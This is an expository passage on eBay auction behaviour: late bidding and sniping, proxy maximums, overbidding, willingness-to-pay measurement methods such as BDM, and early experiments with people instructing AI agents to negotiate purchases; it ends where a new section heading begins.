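Antiques drew more late bids on eBay than computers did. One sentence in the paper's conclusion reverses this, but its data and regressions are clear, as is the abstract of Roth and Ockenfels's 2000 working paper. The difference fits their idea that dealers bid late to hide what they know about an antique. It did not recur when Ockenfels and Roth collected another 308 eBay auctions from October 2000. They suggest that the experts may have moved to eBay's new site for auction houses and dealers. That is possible, but the evidence about experts is still much weaker than the evidence about closing rules.

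### What late bidders said they were doing

Roth and Ockenfels also sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute of an eBay auction. Only 20% replied. Those who did were more experienced than late bidders in general, with an average feedback score of 83, compared with 64 for all last-minute bidders in the eBay sample and 29 for all bidders.

Of those who answered, 91% said they had typically planned from early on to bid late. Most of them wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. About 88% said they had a clear idea early in the auction of what they were willing to pay, although some also said that other people's bids sometimes influenced them. About 10%, mostly people with high feedback scores who bid on antiques, did not want to share what they knew. One wrote that when a known expert bids, "you have authenticated the item for free". Fewer than 10%, mostly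 people with no feedback, seemed unaware that eBay would bid on their behalf.

So most of these late bidders understood the proxy and had a limit in mind, but deliberately waited until the end to enter it. The exact percentages are imprecise because few people replied. The survey also left out everyone who bid early, including the beginners who were most likely to misunderstand the system.

Sniping by hand was unreliable. More than 90% of the respondents never used sniping software, though many kept several browser windows open and set their computer clocks to eBay's time. Eighty-six percent had at least once started to place a bid that didn't arrive before the auction closed. About 90% said something had sometimes come up that kept them from bidding at all. The median respondent estimated the chance of each problem at 10%. If the two risks are independent, about 19% of planned late bids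 would fail, which is close to the one in five assumed in the earlier examples of the lamp and the book.

A sniping service removes the second risk, that the bidder will forget or be called away, by placing the bid automatically. Esnipe, which published its success rates, reported that an average of 4.5% of its late bids failed to get through in September 2000. Esnipe itself sold for $35,877.77 in an eBay auction that December, and the winning bid arrived 14 seconds before the end.

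Sniping services placed few of the bids on eBay, and their users tended to be experienced. Hu and Bolivar (2008), in *Online Auctions Efficiency*, examined 855,420 auctions, a quarter of all those that ended on eBay's American site in the first week of July 2007. They worked at eBay and could recognise the services by their internet addresses. The services placed 0.67% of all bids, and their users had a median feedback score of 407, compared with 60 for bidders in general. Late bids by any method made up 8.4% of the total, and the number of bids per second peaked five seconds before the close.

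### Raising the maximum

When Roth and Ockenfels gathered their first records, eBay showed only each person's last bid. From October 2000 it showed every bid, so they could see who had changed their maximum. In their 308 auctions from that month, 1,339 bidders placed 2,535 bids. About 62% bid once, and the other 38% raised their maximum at least once. Those who raised it had less experience on average, and people placed more bids when others in the same auction were also bidding repeatedly.

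Some eBay bidders still placed multiple bids after the site's early years. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, used eBay's internal data from 2009 to 2011 and found that bidders placed more than one bid 29% of the time and five or more 4.4% of the time.

When a bidder raises their maximum, their first figure was not final, but there are several possible reasons for the change. The bidder might have started low on purpose or misunderstood the proxy. They might have learned something from other people's bids, or thought hard about their limit only after someone outbid them. The contest itself might also have made them want the item more, which people often call auction fever.

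Podwol and Schneider (2011), in *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand*, tested for auction fever by selling 420 film DVDs on eBay in matched pairs. Each pair offered identical DVDs at the same time, with one auction opening at $0.99 and the other at $6.85 on average. By the time the price in the first auction reached the other's opening price, it had attracted an average of 4.8 bidders and 7.6 bids. If this competition pushed up people's limits, the auctions that opened at $0.99 should have ended higher. But among pairs in which both auctions passed the higher opening price, the final prices were about equal. So fever probably isn't the main reason people raise their bids on cheap DVDs, though it might be for a rare collectible.

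Economists who estimate demand often treat eBay bids as if they were sealed bids equal to each person's value. Zeithammer and Adams (2010), in *The Sealed-Bid Abstraction in Online Auctions*, checked this assumption with five tests based on the size and timing of the two highest bids. It failed in all three markets they studied: MP3 players, DVDs and used cars, apparently because of less experienced bidders. They then estimated a model in which some people enter their value and others react to rivals. A reactive bidder stops raising his bid once he is in the lead. If a sniper then beats him, his last bid may be far below what he would have paid, and anyone who treats it as his value will underestimate demand.

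*Do Bids Equal Values on eBay?* (2010), a commentary in the same journal, accepts that these patterns cast doubt on the usual assumption. But it argues that several of the tests check side assumptions about bidders and do not directly test whether bids equal values. It also questions whether the estimates can predict what would happen if sellers changed their prices. In a rejoinder, *Causes and Implications of Some Bidders Not Conforming to the Sealed-Bid Abstraction*, Zeithammer and Adams concede that they would need a fuller model to predict confidently what would happen under different minimum prices.

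The behaviour of newcomers also suggests that some people did not enter their true limits. Backus and colleagues looked at first-time bidders who were winning five minutes before the close and then lost. Some lost the lead in the last three seconds, with no time to respond, and others lost it slightly earlier. The timing should not matter to someone who had entered her true limit. Yet about 51% of those who lost the lead in the last three seconds did not bid in another eBay auction within a year, compared with about 48% of those who lost it earlier.

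The size of the effect is uncertain. Adjusting for the broad category of goods cut the difference from 3.3 percentage points to 1.4. But Backus and colleagues suspected that even the larger figure was too low, because snipers are more common on items with few bidders, and people have the most reason to come back to eBay for those items.

To get around this, the researchers used time zones. When it is midnight in New York, many Californians are still bidding by hand, so the price is more likely to rise before the last few seconds. When it is midnight in California, most of the country is asleep, but sniping software still bids. Among losing newcomers whose auctions closed at midnight local time, about 8% in the East lost the lead in the last three seconds, compared with almost 15% in the West. Using this difference and adding controls, the researchers estimated the effect of sniping on whether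 newcomers return at about 15 to 18 percentage points. These estimates hold only if time zones affect whether people return only through sniping.

A range from 1 to 18 points is very wide. The simpler comparison is more informative, because the difference disappeared there when the researchers counted everyone who lost the lead in the last six seconds as sniped. Newcomers seem to have minded losing the lead only when they had no chance to bid again, which suggests that many of them would have bid more.

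### Seeing the winner's maximum

eBay's public records list the losing bids but omit the most interesting number, the winner's maximum. Bapna, Jank and Shmueli (2006), in *Consumer Surplus in Online Auctions*, obtained it by running a free sniping service of their own called Cniper. When a Cniper user won an auction, they could compare the maximum that person had authorised with the price. For instance, one user authorised $180 for a Nokia phone and got it for $170.

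Cniper users won 4,514 auctions in the sample, which covers January to April 2004. The median price was $14.82, and the median gap between the winner's maximum and the price was $3.61. In 368 auctions, about 8%, the winner paid their full maximum. The published version of *Consumer Surplus in Online Auctions* (2008) puts the median gap at $4 or more.

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she did pay. The gap that Bapna and colleagues measured equals this surplus only if users entered their true limits, which the researchers had to assume. Some features of Cniper make the assumption reasonable. It usually placed bids eight or nine seconds before the close, when rivals had almost no time to react, and it was free, so users had no fee to subtract from their limits. Users could also change their maximum until the last minute, but they left 95% of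 bids unchanged.

That differs sharply from the 38% of bidders on eBay itself who raised their maximum in October 2000. But people who seek out a sniping service are unusual, and may simply have stopped watching the auction.

The maximums also seem to have been approximate. The gaps in US dollar auctions bunch at multiples of 50 cents: 75 were exactly $1, while only 10 were $0.99. Bapna and colleagues attribute the bunching to eBay's fixed increments, but increments alone could not produce it if bids were spread evenly across the cents, so bidders must also have favoured round numbers. Few people's limits are likely to be exactly $20, so a buyer who enters that figure has probably rounded, much as Joan did when she put her limit at about $150.

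Hu and Bolivar worked at eBay, so they could see winners' maximum bids without relying on a sniping service. The winner's maximum exceeded the price in 81.5% of auctions. They measured the gap as a percentage of a value between the two that was closer to the price when there were more bids, and the median was 14.9%.

The gap was 1.6% for iPhones and over 50% for photographic images from before 1940. Hu and Bolivar explain that iPhones had a known market price and that anyone who lost one auction could bid on another phone. Bidders therefore didn't need to go far above the usual price, however much they wanted the phone. An old photograph has no close substitute, so one collector's limit can be far above the next highest.

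People who used sniping services had a median gap of 35.1%, about twice the 18.4% for people who sniped by hand. They may have given their proxies more honest figures. The larger gap could also arise because their rivals had no time to push the price up, or because buyers tended to use these services for rare items, where gaps are large anyway. Hu and Bolivar stress rarity, but their data do not separate these explanations.

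Buyers also seem to take later auctions into account when they choose a maximum. Zeithammer found that people bid less for MP3 players and DVDs when more auctions for substitutes were coming up, according to Chicago Booth's *Strategic Bidding on eBay*. In *Dynamics and Efficiency in Decentralized Online Auction Markets*, Hendricks and Sorensen (2018) later used detailed eBay data to estimate a model of buyers facing a stream of overlapping auctions.

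Bapna and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated surplus is too low if Cniper users bid less because they could try another auction. These users may still have stated their true limits, since the prospect of another auction lowers the limit itself.

### Bidding above a fixed price

When a shop sells the same item at a fixed price, as in Joan's case, researchers can infer an upper bound on a buyer's limit without asking her. Lee and Malmendier (2007), in *The Bidder's Curse*, found such a case on eBay in the board game Cashflow 101. Between February and September 2004, two retailers continuously offered new copies on the site for $129.95, and later $139.95. Anyone who searched for the game would see these offers listed alongside the auctions.

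The final price exceeded the fixed price in 42% of auctions. The gap was more than $10 in 27% of auctions and more than $20 in 16%. Shipping tended to cost more in the auctions, and with shipping included, 73% of buyers paid more than the retailers charged. Lee and Malmendier also collected 1,929 auctions of other goods, from electronics to sports equipment, and found that 48% ended above a fixed price for the same item.

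Only 17% of those who bid on the board game ever went above the fixed price. They had so much influence because an auction selects the highest bidders. The final price passes the fixed price only if at least two bidders go above it. As a rough illustration, if eight people bid independently and each has a 17% chance of going too high, the chance that at least two do is about 41%. *Fishing for fools* (Malmendier and Szeidl, 2020) argues more generally that common kinds of market, including auctions, tend to amplify the effect of such mistakes on prices.

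Lee and Malmendier think inattention is the most likely reason people overbid. People were less likely to bid in an auction when a fixed-price offer appeared close to it on the screen, especially when the auction price was just above the fixed one. This effect was stronger for a bidder's first bid. Perhaps some people noticed the retailer's price at the start but had forgotten it by the time eBay told them they had been outbid. Experience did not help, as bidders with high and low feedback scores overbid equally often. People also did not overbid more after spending longer in an auction.

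Podwol and Schneider offer a less damning explanation for why bidders sometimes went above the fixed price for the same item. At the time, eBay's default search found a listing only if its title contained every word the buyer had typed. In their example, a seller offered the film *Casino Royale* at a fixed price but abbreviated "collector's edition" in the title. A buyer who searched for the full phrase would have seen the auctions and missed the cheaper offer. In their own data, bidders exceeded fixed prices only moderately often, and auctions ended below fixed prices on average. When they re-examined Lee and Malmendier's data, they attributed most of the significant overbidding cases to coding errors and thought ordinary search difficulties could explain much of the rest.

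After the original paper appeared in a journal, Schneider (2016) argued in a comment, also titled *The Bidder's Curse*, that one of the conditions needed to identify irrational behaviour may not have held. FORRT's page on the original paper, part of an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication and quotes Schneider's conclusion that search costs could account for the overbidding. Malmendier (2016), replying under the same title, maintained that Schneider's evidence supported the main findings, but accepted that neither set of data could show how much of the overbidding came from search costs and how much from bias.

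The two explanations have similar implications for someone designing a buying agent. In both, the buyer's limit is too high, and an agent that does its own searches could catch the mistake by telling her where the same item costs less.

Buyers make a similar mistake with postage. Hu and Bolivar compared sales of one iPhone model in the summer of 2007 and found that buyers paid more in total as the shipping fee rose above about $5. Many evidently subtracted too little for shipping when they set their maximum bids. Free shipping also attracted buyers, who paid more in total for phones that came with it.

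### What sniping saved

Sniping did not save buyers much money in the field experiments that Backus and colleagues review, although the strategic case for it is strong. Gray and Reiley found that prices were 2.54% lower when they sniped, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ely and Hossain, who bid on new DVDs, gained about 17 cents per auction. Hu and Bolivar describe this gain as statistically significant, while Backus and colleagues call it economically insignificant, and both can be right. In the same experiment, bidding early had a benefit of about the same size because it discouraged others from joining in.

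These results fit the theory better than they first appear to. Joan gained $39 by sniping the lamp in the earlier example because her only rival was bidding incrementally and could have gone much higher. If two other bidders have already pushed the price close to the second-highest limit, a sniper can save little. A service that loses 4.5% of its bids also costs a buyer about 16 cents on average, if the buyer would otherwise gain $3.61, the median gap among Cniper's winners. The goods and years differ, but a gain of 17 cents is small enough for such a loss to matter.

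We should be more careful with Hu and Bolivar's finding that 52% of late bids won, compared with 22% of all bids. Late bids would win more often even if waiting saved buyers no money, because a bid in the last minute has fewer bids after it and must beat the displayed price to count.

Sellers may have done better without a hard close. Backus and colleagues cite a study by Glover and Raviv in which items sold for substantially more in Yahoo! auctions with a flexible ending than in those with a fixed one. Glover and Raviv suspected that the reason was less sniping. But sellers on Yahoo! could choose how their auctions ended, so those who chose a flexible ending may have differed in other ways.

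Sniping also protects against shill bidding, because a buyer who waits until the last few seconds leaves no early maximum for a seller's accomplice to discover. The accomplice can find a maximum by outbidding it, though he would normally then have to buy the item. But Barbaro and Bracht, cited by Hu and Bolivar, point out that eBay's rules let bidders retract bids and let sellers cancel them. The accomplice can therefore withdraw his bid and bid again just below the buyer's maximum.

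Newspapers reported cases of shill bidding on eBay in 2000, but its frequency is hard to judge from public records because a seller's accomplice who raises the price in small steps looks much like an honest beginner who has misunderstood the proxy. Lee and Malmendier concluded that shills were unlikely to explain the high prices for the board game they studied.

### Three buyers with the same bid

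eBay's own staff can see the winner's maximum, and so can a sniping service when its user wins. Neither can see the limit behind it. Suppose three people each enter $142 for the same headphones, with $8 postage to pay.

Suppose three buyers are using eBay's bidding proxy to bid on headphones. The first has followed eBay's advice and entered her limit of $150, minus postage. The second would pay up to $180 in total but is bidding in stages, and he expects to raise his bid if someone outbids him. The third hasn't noticed that a nearby shop sells the headphones for $130, and she would be annoyed to find out after winning.

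If each of them faced the same rivals and nobody bid more than $142, their bid histories would be identical. A later, higher bid would distinguish the second buyer from the others, but he might not have time to place one, and his last bid might still be below $180. The third buyer's mistake would be detectable only if a researcher had also recorded the shop's price.

A questionnaire cannot fully establish whether people give a proxy their true limit. Of the late bidders Roth and Ockenfels surveyed, 88% said they knew early on what they would pay, but nobody asked them to name the figure and then held them to it. A researcher has to know the limit from some other source, and in a laboratory the researcher can set it.

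## How closely stated limits match true values in the laboratory

In a typical auction experiment, the researcher lets Joan bid on a token and promises to buy it from her for $8.40 if she wins. If she wins it for $6, she keeps the $2.40 difference. Economists call the $8.40 an induced value. She has no other use for the token, so $8.40 is her limit, and the researcher can compare every bid she makes with it.

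### Learning to bid an assigned value

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, assigned each bidder a random value between $6 and $10. There were 30 groups of six people, and the members of each group bid against each other in changing pairs for 20 auctions. An error in pairing the bidders spoiled some of the last two auctions, so the results cover only the first 18. The winner paid at most 25 cents more than the other person's bid.

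Three of the four formats had an early and a late stage. The early stage continued until a round passed with no bids, so bidders always had time to answer a rival. In the late stage, each person could place one more bid. That bid had an 80% chance of arriving in one version of the hard close and always arrived in the other. Under automatic extension, it had an 80% chance of arriving, and the early stage began again if it did. In the fourth format, each person submitted one sealed bid.

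At the start, about 40% of bidders placed a late bid in each of the three longer formats. By the eighteenth auction, the share had fallen to about 10% with automatic extension and risen to 50% with the risky hard close and 80% with the reliable one. Late bidding on eBay and Amazon differed in the same direction, but people chose which of those sites to use. In the laboratory, bidders were assigned to rules at random, so the rule itself must have caused the difference.

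The two hard-close formats also help explain why people snipe. If bidders were waiting together in the hope that some bids would get lost, they should not have sniped in the format where every bid arrived. They sniped more in that format, which suggests that they were mainly taking advantage of rivals who raised their bids in small steps. The difference in sniping between the two formats is borderline over all 18 auctions, but clear in the second half, when people had some experience.

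The table shows how close people's final bids came to their assigned values.

| Format | Within 25 cents of value, all 18 auctions | Within 25 cents, 18th auction | Exactly equal to value, 18th auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | 37% | 53% | 11% |
| Automatic extension | 39% | 40% | 17% |
| Hard close, late bids always arrive | 49% | 63% | 31% |
| Hard close, late bids arrive 80% of the time | 59% | 73% | 33% |

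Someone naming amounts between $6 and $10 at random would come within 25 cents of the item's value about 12% of the time, so these people clearly had some idea of what to do. Still, even in the best format, more than a quarter of them missed by more than 25 cents in their eighteenth auction, although the screen showed them exactly what the item was worth to them. The figures for that auction come from only 36 to 48 people per format, so the gap between 63% and 73% could easily be chance.

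The low figure for automatic extension may not reflect mistakes. Suppose the token is worth $9 to Joan and $7 to Peter. Once she leads with a bid of $7.50 and he gives up, she has no reason to enter $9, because she could raise her bid if he came back. Her last bid then shows only that her limit is at least $7.50. This format also gave the item to the person with the higher value more often than any other format did. A proxy that can always check back with its user may do well with a figure below her limit.

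People learned more slowly in sealed-bid auctions. Until about the seventh auction, their final bids were well below those in the other formats. A sealed bidder who hopes to get a $9 token for $5 finds out that he bid too little only when the auction is over. In an open auction, he sees a rival overtake him and can raise his bid at once, so he can learn several times in one auction. With a hard close, a sniper sometimes takes the token at a price the bidder would have beaten. Automatic extension prevents this, so people who bid in small steps have less reason to learn to enter their full value.

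By the end, a little over half of the sealed bids were also close to value. This suggests that people can learn the rule with practice, but a buyer who wants one pair of headphones does not get eighteen tries to learn it.

### Bidding more than the item is worth

The typical bidder in Ariely and colleagues' study started too low, but in earlier experiments with sealed second-price auctions, bidders bid too high. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, told each bidder what the item was worth to them, but drew the values so that one person's high value made high values for others more likely. Prices in the second-price auctions stayed above the level that truthful bidding would have produced. The theory fitted much better in English auctions, where the price rises openly. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Bidder Behaviour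 in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions*, report that bidders systematically behaved differently in the two formats, although theory treats them as strategically equivalent.

Overbidding was milder in the 2005 experiment, at less than 20% in the sealed format and less than 10% in the open ones.

People may keep overbidding partly because it seldom costs them money. Suppose Joan values an item at $150 and bids $180, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. Her extra $30 costs her money only when the rival bid falls between $150 and $180, which happens one time in ten. The mistake costs her an average of $1.50 per auction, and most of the time she sees no sign of it.

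In an English auction, she would have to keep bidding while the screen showed a price above $150. EconPort, an online economics handbook, notes that bidders in these auctions can compare the current price with their value and see a loss coming.

Experience on eBay doesn't seem to teach people to bid their values. In *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011) ran sealed second-price auctions over the internet with people who had traded a great deal on the site. They still tended not to bid their values, though unlike the novices in earlier studies, they were no more likely to bid too much than too little. The seller's revenue did not differ significantly from what truthful bidding would have brought, but the auctions captured much less of the possible gain from trade than earlier laboratory auctions had.

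Both results can hold because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the price. If Joan values an item at $150 and Peter at $120, truthful bidding gives it to Joan for $120. If she bids $120 and he bids $150, Peter gets the item, but the price is still $120, so the seller's average prices don't reveal the errors. Peter gains nothing, and the $30 that Joan would have gained is lost.

People also misreport when the stakes are higher and the advice is better. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospital jobs. Applicants rank the jobs and have almost no chance of gaining by misstating their preferences. The program prominently advises them to rank truthfully, yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had not. In a paid experiment with medical students who had recently been through the process, 23% submitted untruthful rankings.

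### Why a rising clock helps

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a reason why people do better in an ascending auction. In the laboratory version, a clock shows a rising price and each bidder decides only whether to stay in or leave.

Suppose the clock shows $100 and Joan's limit is $150. If she leaves now, she gains nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if she stays and plans to leave at $150. So she should stay, and she doesn't have to think about Peter to decide. Once the price passes $150, she can't do better by staying than by leaving, because any purchase would lose her money.

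Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the moment when a person would first depart from it, its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Staying until $150 in the clock auction passes this test, but bidding $150 in the sealed auction does not. The worst result of that bid is to gain nothing, while the best result of bidding $180 is to win at, say, $20 and gain $130. To see that $180 is no better, Joan must compare her two bids against each bid Peter might make, one at a time, which many people evidently don't do in their heads.

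Li compared sealed and clock auctions, with 18 groups of four students in each format, and measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value. The average error in the sealed auctions was $8.04 over the first five rounds and $4.99 over the next five, compared with $3.19 and $1.77 in the clock auctions. A winner could expect to make about $4 if everyone bid truthfully, so the average errors in the sealed auctions were larger than the winner's expected profit.

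However, a clock also changes what people see. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a treatment in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock rise to determine the result, without being able to act. Li's theory predicts no improvement, because the rules are still those of the sealed auction. Yet this passive clock removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which people saw their rivals leave.

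The paper's explanation is that a bidder in a sealed-bid auction submits a single number and is not led to compare it with anything. Watching the price climb towards her bid prompts Joan to consider whether she would want to be in or out at the next price. The rest of the improvement must come from bidding live, seeing rivals leave, or both. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that learning depends on the content of feedback and, to a large extent, on its presentation.

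This is good news for anyone designing a form or a chat window, because presentation is easy to change. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) tests one such change on AI bidders. The auction keeps its sealed second-price rule, but the instructions describe a bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically drop out of a rising auction. A shopping agent could describe a maximum price to its user in the same way.

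### Asking about a good that only the buyer can value

Nobody can assign Joan a value for real headphones. To measure what they are worth to her, researchers need a procedure that makes honesty her best policy, and then they have to hope that she sees this. The most common one for a single buyer is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM, which dates from 1964. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe how it works:

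1. Joan states the most she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the headphones at the drawn price.
4. If the price is higher, she cannot buy them.

Suppose she says $150. If the draw is $100, she pays $100, and if it is $170, she doesn't get the headphones. Her figure determines whether she buys, but not the price. She is in effect bidding against a random number in a second-price auction, and the same argument for telling the truth applies.

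The penalty for a wrong answer is small, though. Suppose Joan's true limit is v, she states b, and the researcher draws a price between zero and R, with every price equally likely. If she understates her limit, she misses a good purchase whenever the price falls between b and v. That happens with probability (v − b)/R, and she misses an average gain of (v − b)/2 when it does. The expected cost is therefore (v − b)²/(2R), and overstating by the same amount costs the same. If R is $300 and her limit is $150, saying $120 costs her $1.50 on average and saying $140 costs about 17 cents, so she has little reason to work out whether her limit is $140 or $150.

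Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested the BDM on a card that people could exchange for $2 in cash, so everyone knew its value. The BDM should have produced answers of $2, but it did not. Cason and Plott attributed the discrepancy to people misunderstanding the game. Their results fit the idea that many people took it for a first-price auction, in which they would trade at the price they named.

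Suppose Joan makes this mistake when buying a $2 card, and the researcher will draw a price between $0 and $4. She wrongly believes she will pay whatever she writes down, so she thinks writing $2 would leave her no profit. She writes $1 instead, which would be the best compromise between a good price and a good chance of buying if she were right about the rules. A researcher who took her answer at face value would conclude that the card is worth only $1 to her. Under the real rules, her answer costs her 12.5 cents on average, which she might never notice.

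Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the results of Cason and Plott, who warn against assuming that people's choices simply reveal their preferences, since a mistake about the rules can look like an unusual preference.

But misunderstanding the rules does not fully explain the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to demand more to give up an object they own than they would pay to get it. Cason and Plott suggested that misreadings of the BDM might account for it. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this with a version of the procedure that uses a list of prices. The researchers checked whether people correctly valued something with a known monetary value, and whether they could calculate the payoffs from their own choices. Those who passed both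 checks still showed a robust endowment effect, so people who understand the question can evidently still give a figure that depends on whether they already own the object.

### Saying a price and paying it

Most people who ask buyers for their price limits, such as companies planning a new product, don't require them to buy anything. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies that measured both what people said they would pay and what they would pay when they had to buy. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% higher. If that average applied to Joan and she casually answered $150, her real limit would be about $124.

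It may well not apply to her. The gap was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people put more effort into finding and comparing. Schmidt and Bijmolt had expected a larger gap for expensive products because a hypothetical purchase does not use up anyone's budget, so people can name amounts they could not afford. The gap was also larger in studies that asked the same people both questions than in studies that asked different people.

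Many of the figures from real payments come from BDM procedures and second-price auctions, so they contain the errors described above. If buyers understate their limits because they mistake the BDM for a first-price auction, the true gap between what they say they would pay and what they would actually pay is smaller than 21%. If they overbid in second-price auctions, the gap is larger.

The most useful result for a buying agent is Schmidt and Bijmolt's finding that indirect methods overstate what people would pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions do. Some pricing textbooks say that direct questions are close to worthless and recommend an indirect method called conjoint analysis. In that method, Joan chooses repeatedly between products that differ in several ways, such as wired headphones at $120, wireless ones at $160, or neither, and software infers what she would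 pay. Many researchers had expected it to be more accurate because it resembles shopping more than an interview does.

So asking "What is the most you would pay?" works better than its reputation suggests, at least when both kinds of question are hypothetical. Whether a shopping agent's question is hypothetical depends on what the agent does with the answer. On eBay, a maximum bid is a commitment. If an agent will come back for approval before it pays, Joan can answer loosely, like a survey respondent. If it will buy without asking again, she has a reason to think harder, but only if she knows that, so the agent should tell her before she answers.

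### Limits that depend on the question

A direct question can be open ("What is the most you would pay?") or closed ("Would you pay $180?"). Researchers sometimes ask several closed questions and then an open one. A closed question is easier to answer, but it suggests a price to someone who may not have one in mind. Psychologists call that price an anchor if it pulls the person's own estimate towards it. In *Hitting the bullseye*, Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues use anchoring theory to analyse how open and closed questions distort the answers people give about new products.

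Anchoring is hard to detect in ordinary shopping because prices carry information. If Joan sees headphones listed at $249 and raises her limit, she may have reasonably inferred that they are better than she thought. To rule this out, an experimenter can show each person a price drawn at random, say that it is random, and then ask for their limit. If people who saw $200 give higher limits than people who saw $50, the number has influenced them even though it gave no information about the product. Also using the BDM would give participants a reason to answer carefully, but it would not remove the misunderstandings that Cason and Plott found.

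A buyer who knows that a shop sells the same headphones for $150 has a good reason to ignore a random figure of $200, while a buyer who has never priced headphones has much less information to judge it by. An agent should therefore, if it can, get the buyer's answer to an open question about her limit before showing her a seller's "was" price or suggesting a figure. It should still tell her about a genuine alternative, because that changes what her limit ought to be.

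Schmidt and Bijmolt quote a 2007 paper by Wang and co-authors on the lack of consensus about how best to measure a reservation price. One difficulty is that a buyer's limit may be a range rather than a single price. Joan may be sure that she would buy the headphones at $130, sure that she would not at $165, and unsure at any price in between. If a form requires one number, she might type $150 or just as easily $140.

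An agent can instead ask the buyer for two prices. If Joan gives $130 and $165, the agent buys below $130, keeps looking above $165, and asks her about any price in between. She has to decide only if it finds a price in that range. This fits Rasmusen's argument that working out a value is worth the effort only when the price is close to the buyer's rough estimate.

Giving the agent two prices adds the risk that it will treat $165 as permission to pay that much and buy at a price Joan might have refused. A seller who learned the upper figure would also be tempted to aim for it. So the agent needs an unambiguous instruction to check with Joan before paying anything above the lower price.

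### Telling the errors apart

If Joan tells a proxy her limit is $120 but would pay $150, she may have misunderstood the rule, not worked out her limit, or understated it on purpose. Experiments can distinguish these explanations, which is not possible from the stated limit alone.

| What the researcher does | What a discrepancy suggests |
|---|---|
| Assigns the value, and uses a rule under which honesty pays | The person misunderstood the rule |
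| Picks out people who pass a test with a known value, then checks whether a random number changes their limit for an ordinary good | The person had not settled on a limit |
| Assigns the value, and compares reports to an agent that buys at fixed prices with reports to one that bargains | The person understated the limit to influence the bargaining |

The auction and card experiments use the first design. The screen displays Joan's limit, so she can't be unsure of it, and if she understood the rule she would see no profit in misstating it. A false answer therefore suggests that she misunderstood the rule. But she might also have been careless over small sums or wanted to win for its own sake, so it is useful to test whether she can work out her own payoffs as well.

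Those experiments reveal little about deliberate understatement because their rules remove the incentive for it. The third design restores that incentive. Suppose Joan, whose assigned value is $150, tells the fixed-price agent $150 but the bargaining agent $120. Her answer to the fixed-price agent shows that she knows her limit and can report it, so the $30 difference is probably a tactic. A comprehension test matters here too, since she might wrongly think the bargaining agent will open with her figure.

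Buyers who misunderstand the rule need a clearer question. Asked "What is your bid?", Joan may think of a price she would like to pay. An agent could instead explain that it will try to pay less than her figure, may buy at any price up to it, and will walk away at a dollar more. It could then ask, "If the cheapest pair costs $155, should I leave it?" If she has just said $150 but wants the agent to buy at $155, she can correct her limit before she misses a purchase. The agent should promise that a higher figure won't raise the price only if that is true, as when a shop's price is fixed regardless of her answer.

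A buyer who has not settled on a limit needs information about the product and the alternatives, and perhaps a real offer to react to. A better explanation won't help her. The agent should accept a rough answer or a range, and ask again when an actual price makes the question worth her time.

If Joan is understating her limit on purpose, asking her repeatedly may just produce the same false figure. She may have good reason to understate it, for instance because the agent tends to concede as much as it is allowed to. Evidence that the agent bargains well and keeps her limit from sellers might persuade her to be candid.

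If a buyer tells an agent her limit is $120 and a good pair turns up at $130, the agent often can't tell whether she would be glad to hear about it or is holding out for a lower price. The agent can tell her about the offer without making a counteroffer above $120. Her answer then applies only to that pair at that price, and the limit for any further bargaining stays at $120 until she changes it.

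## What happens when people instruct AI agents to trade for them

A bidding proxy needs only one number from Joan because the rules of the auction decide everything else. An AI agent that haggles for her also has to choose an opening offer and decide when to concede and when to walk away. If her instructions don't cover these choices, the agent has to make them itself. Researchers have begun to test how well people instruct such agents. Participants write the instructions or give them in an interview, and the agents then trade.

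### One car, two limits and hundreds of prompts

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts, or written instructions, for AI agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Those figures were the two sides' price limits, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

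Everyone wrote one prompt for a buying agent and another for a selling agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting the prompts. The bonus was the average of the two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. If someone's buying agent paid $19,500, a gain of $2,500, and their selling agent got $19,000, a gain of $1,000, they would have earned $1.75.

The price limits were induced values, meaning the experimenters assigned them, as in the auction experiments. So if one person's agent did better than another's, the reason had to be the prompt, the opponent or chance.

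eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated buyers, says that 299 people instructed agents and another 304 bargained with each other directly. The agents all ran on the same model and met in a round robin, with up to 12 rounds in each negotiation.

eLLMo reports that the variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher when agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves, even though the agents were all built on a single model. That is a modest increase, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% higher. There was a larger change in the share of deals that divided the $4,000 equally, at a price of $20,000, which fell from about 35% between people to about 14% between agents. Some selling agents ended up with almost none of the $4,000.

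The custom of meeting in the middle protects people who bargain badly. If Joan haggled in person over the $60 between her limit and the private seller's minimum, both might feel that the midpoint, $120, was fair, and she would get half the gain without any skill. If two agents haggle instead, she can't count on that unless somebody has told them to consider fairness.

### What a price limit leaves out

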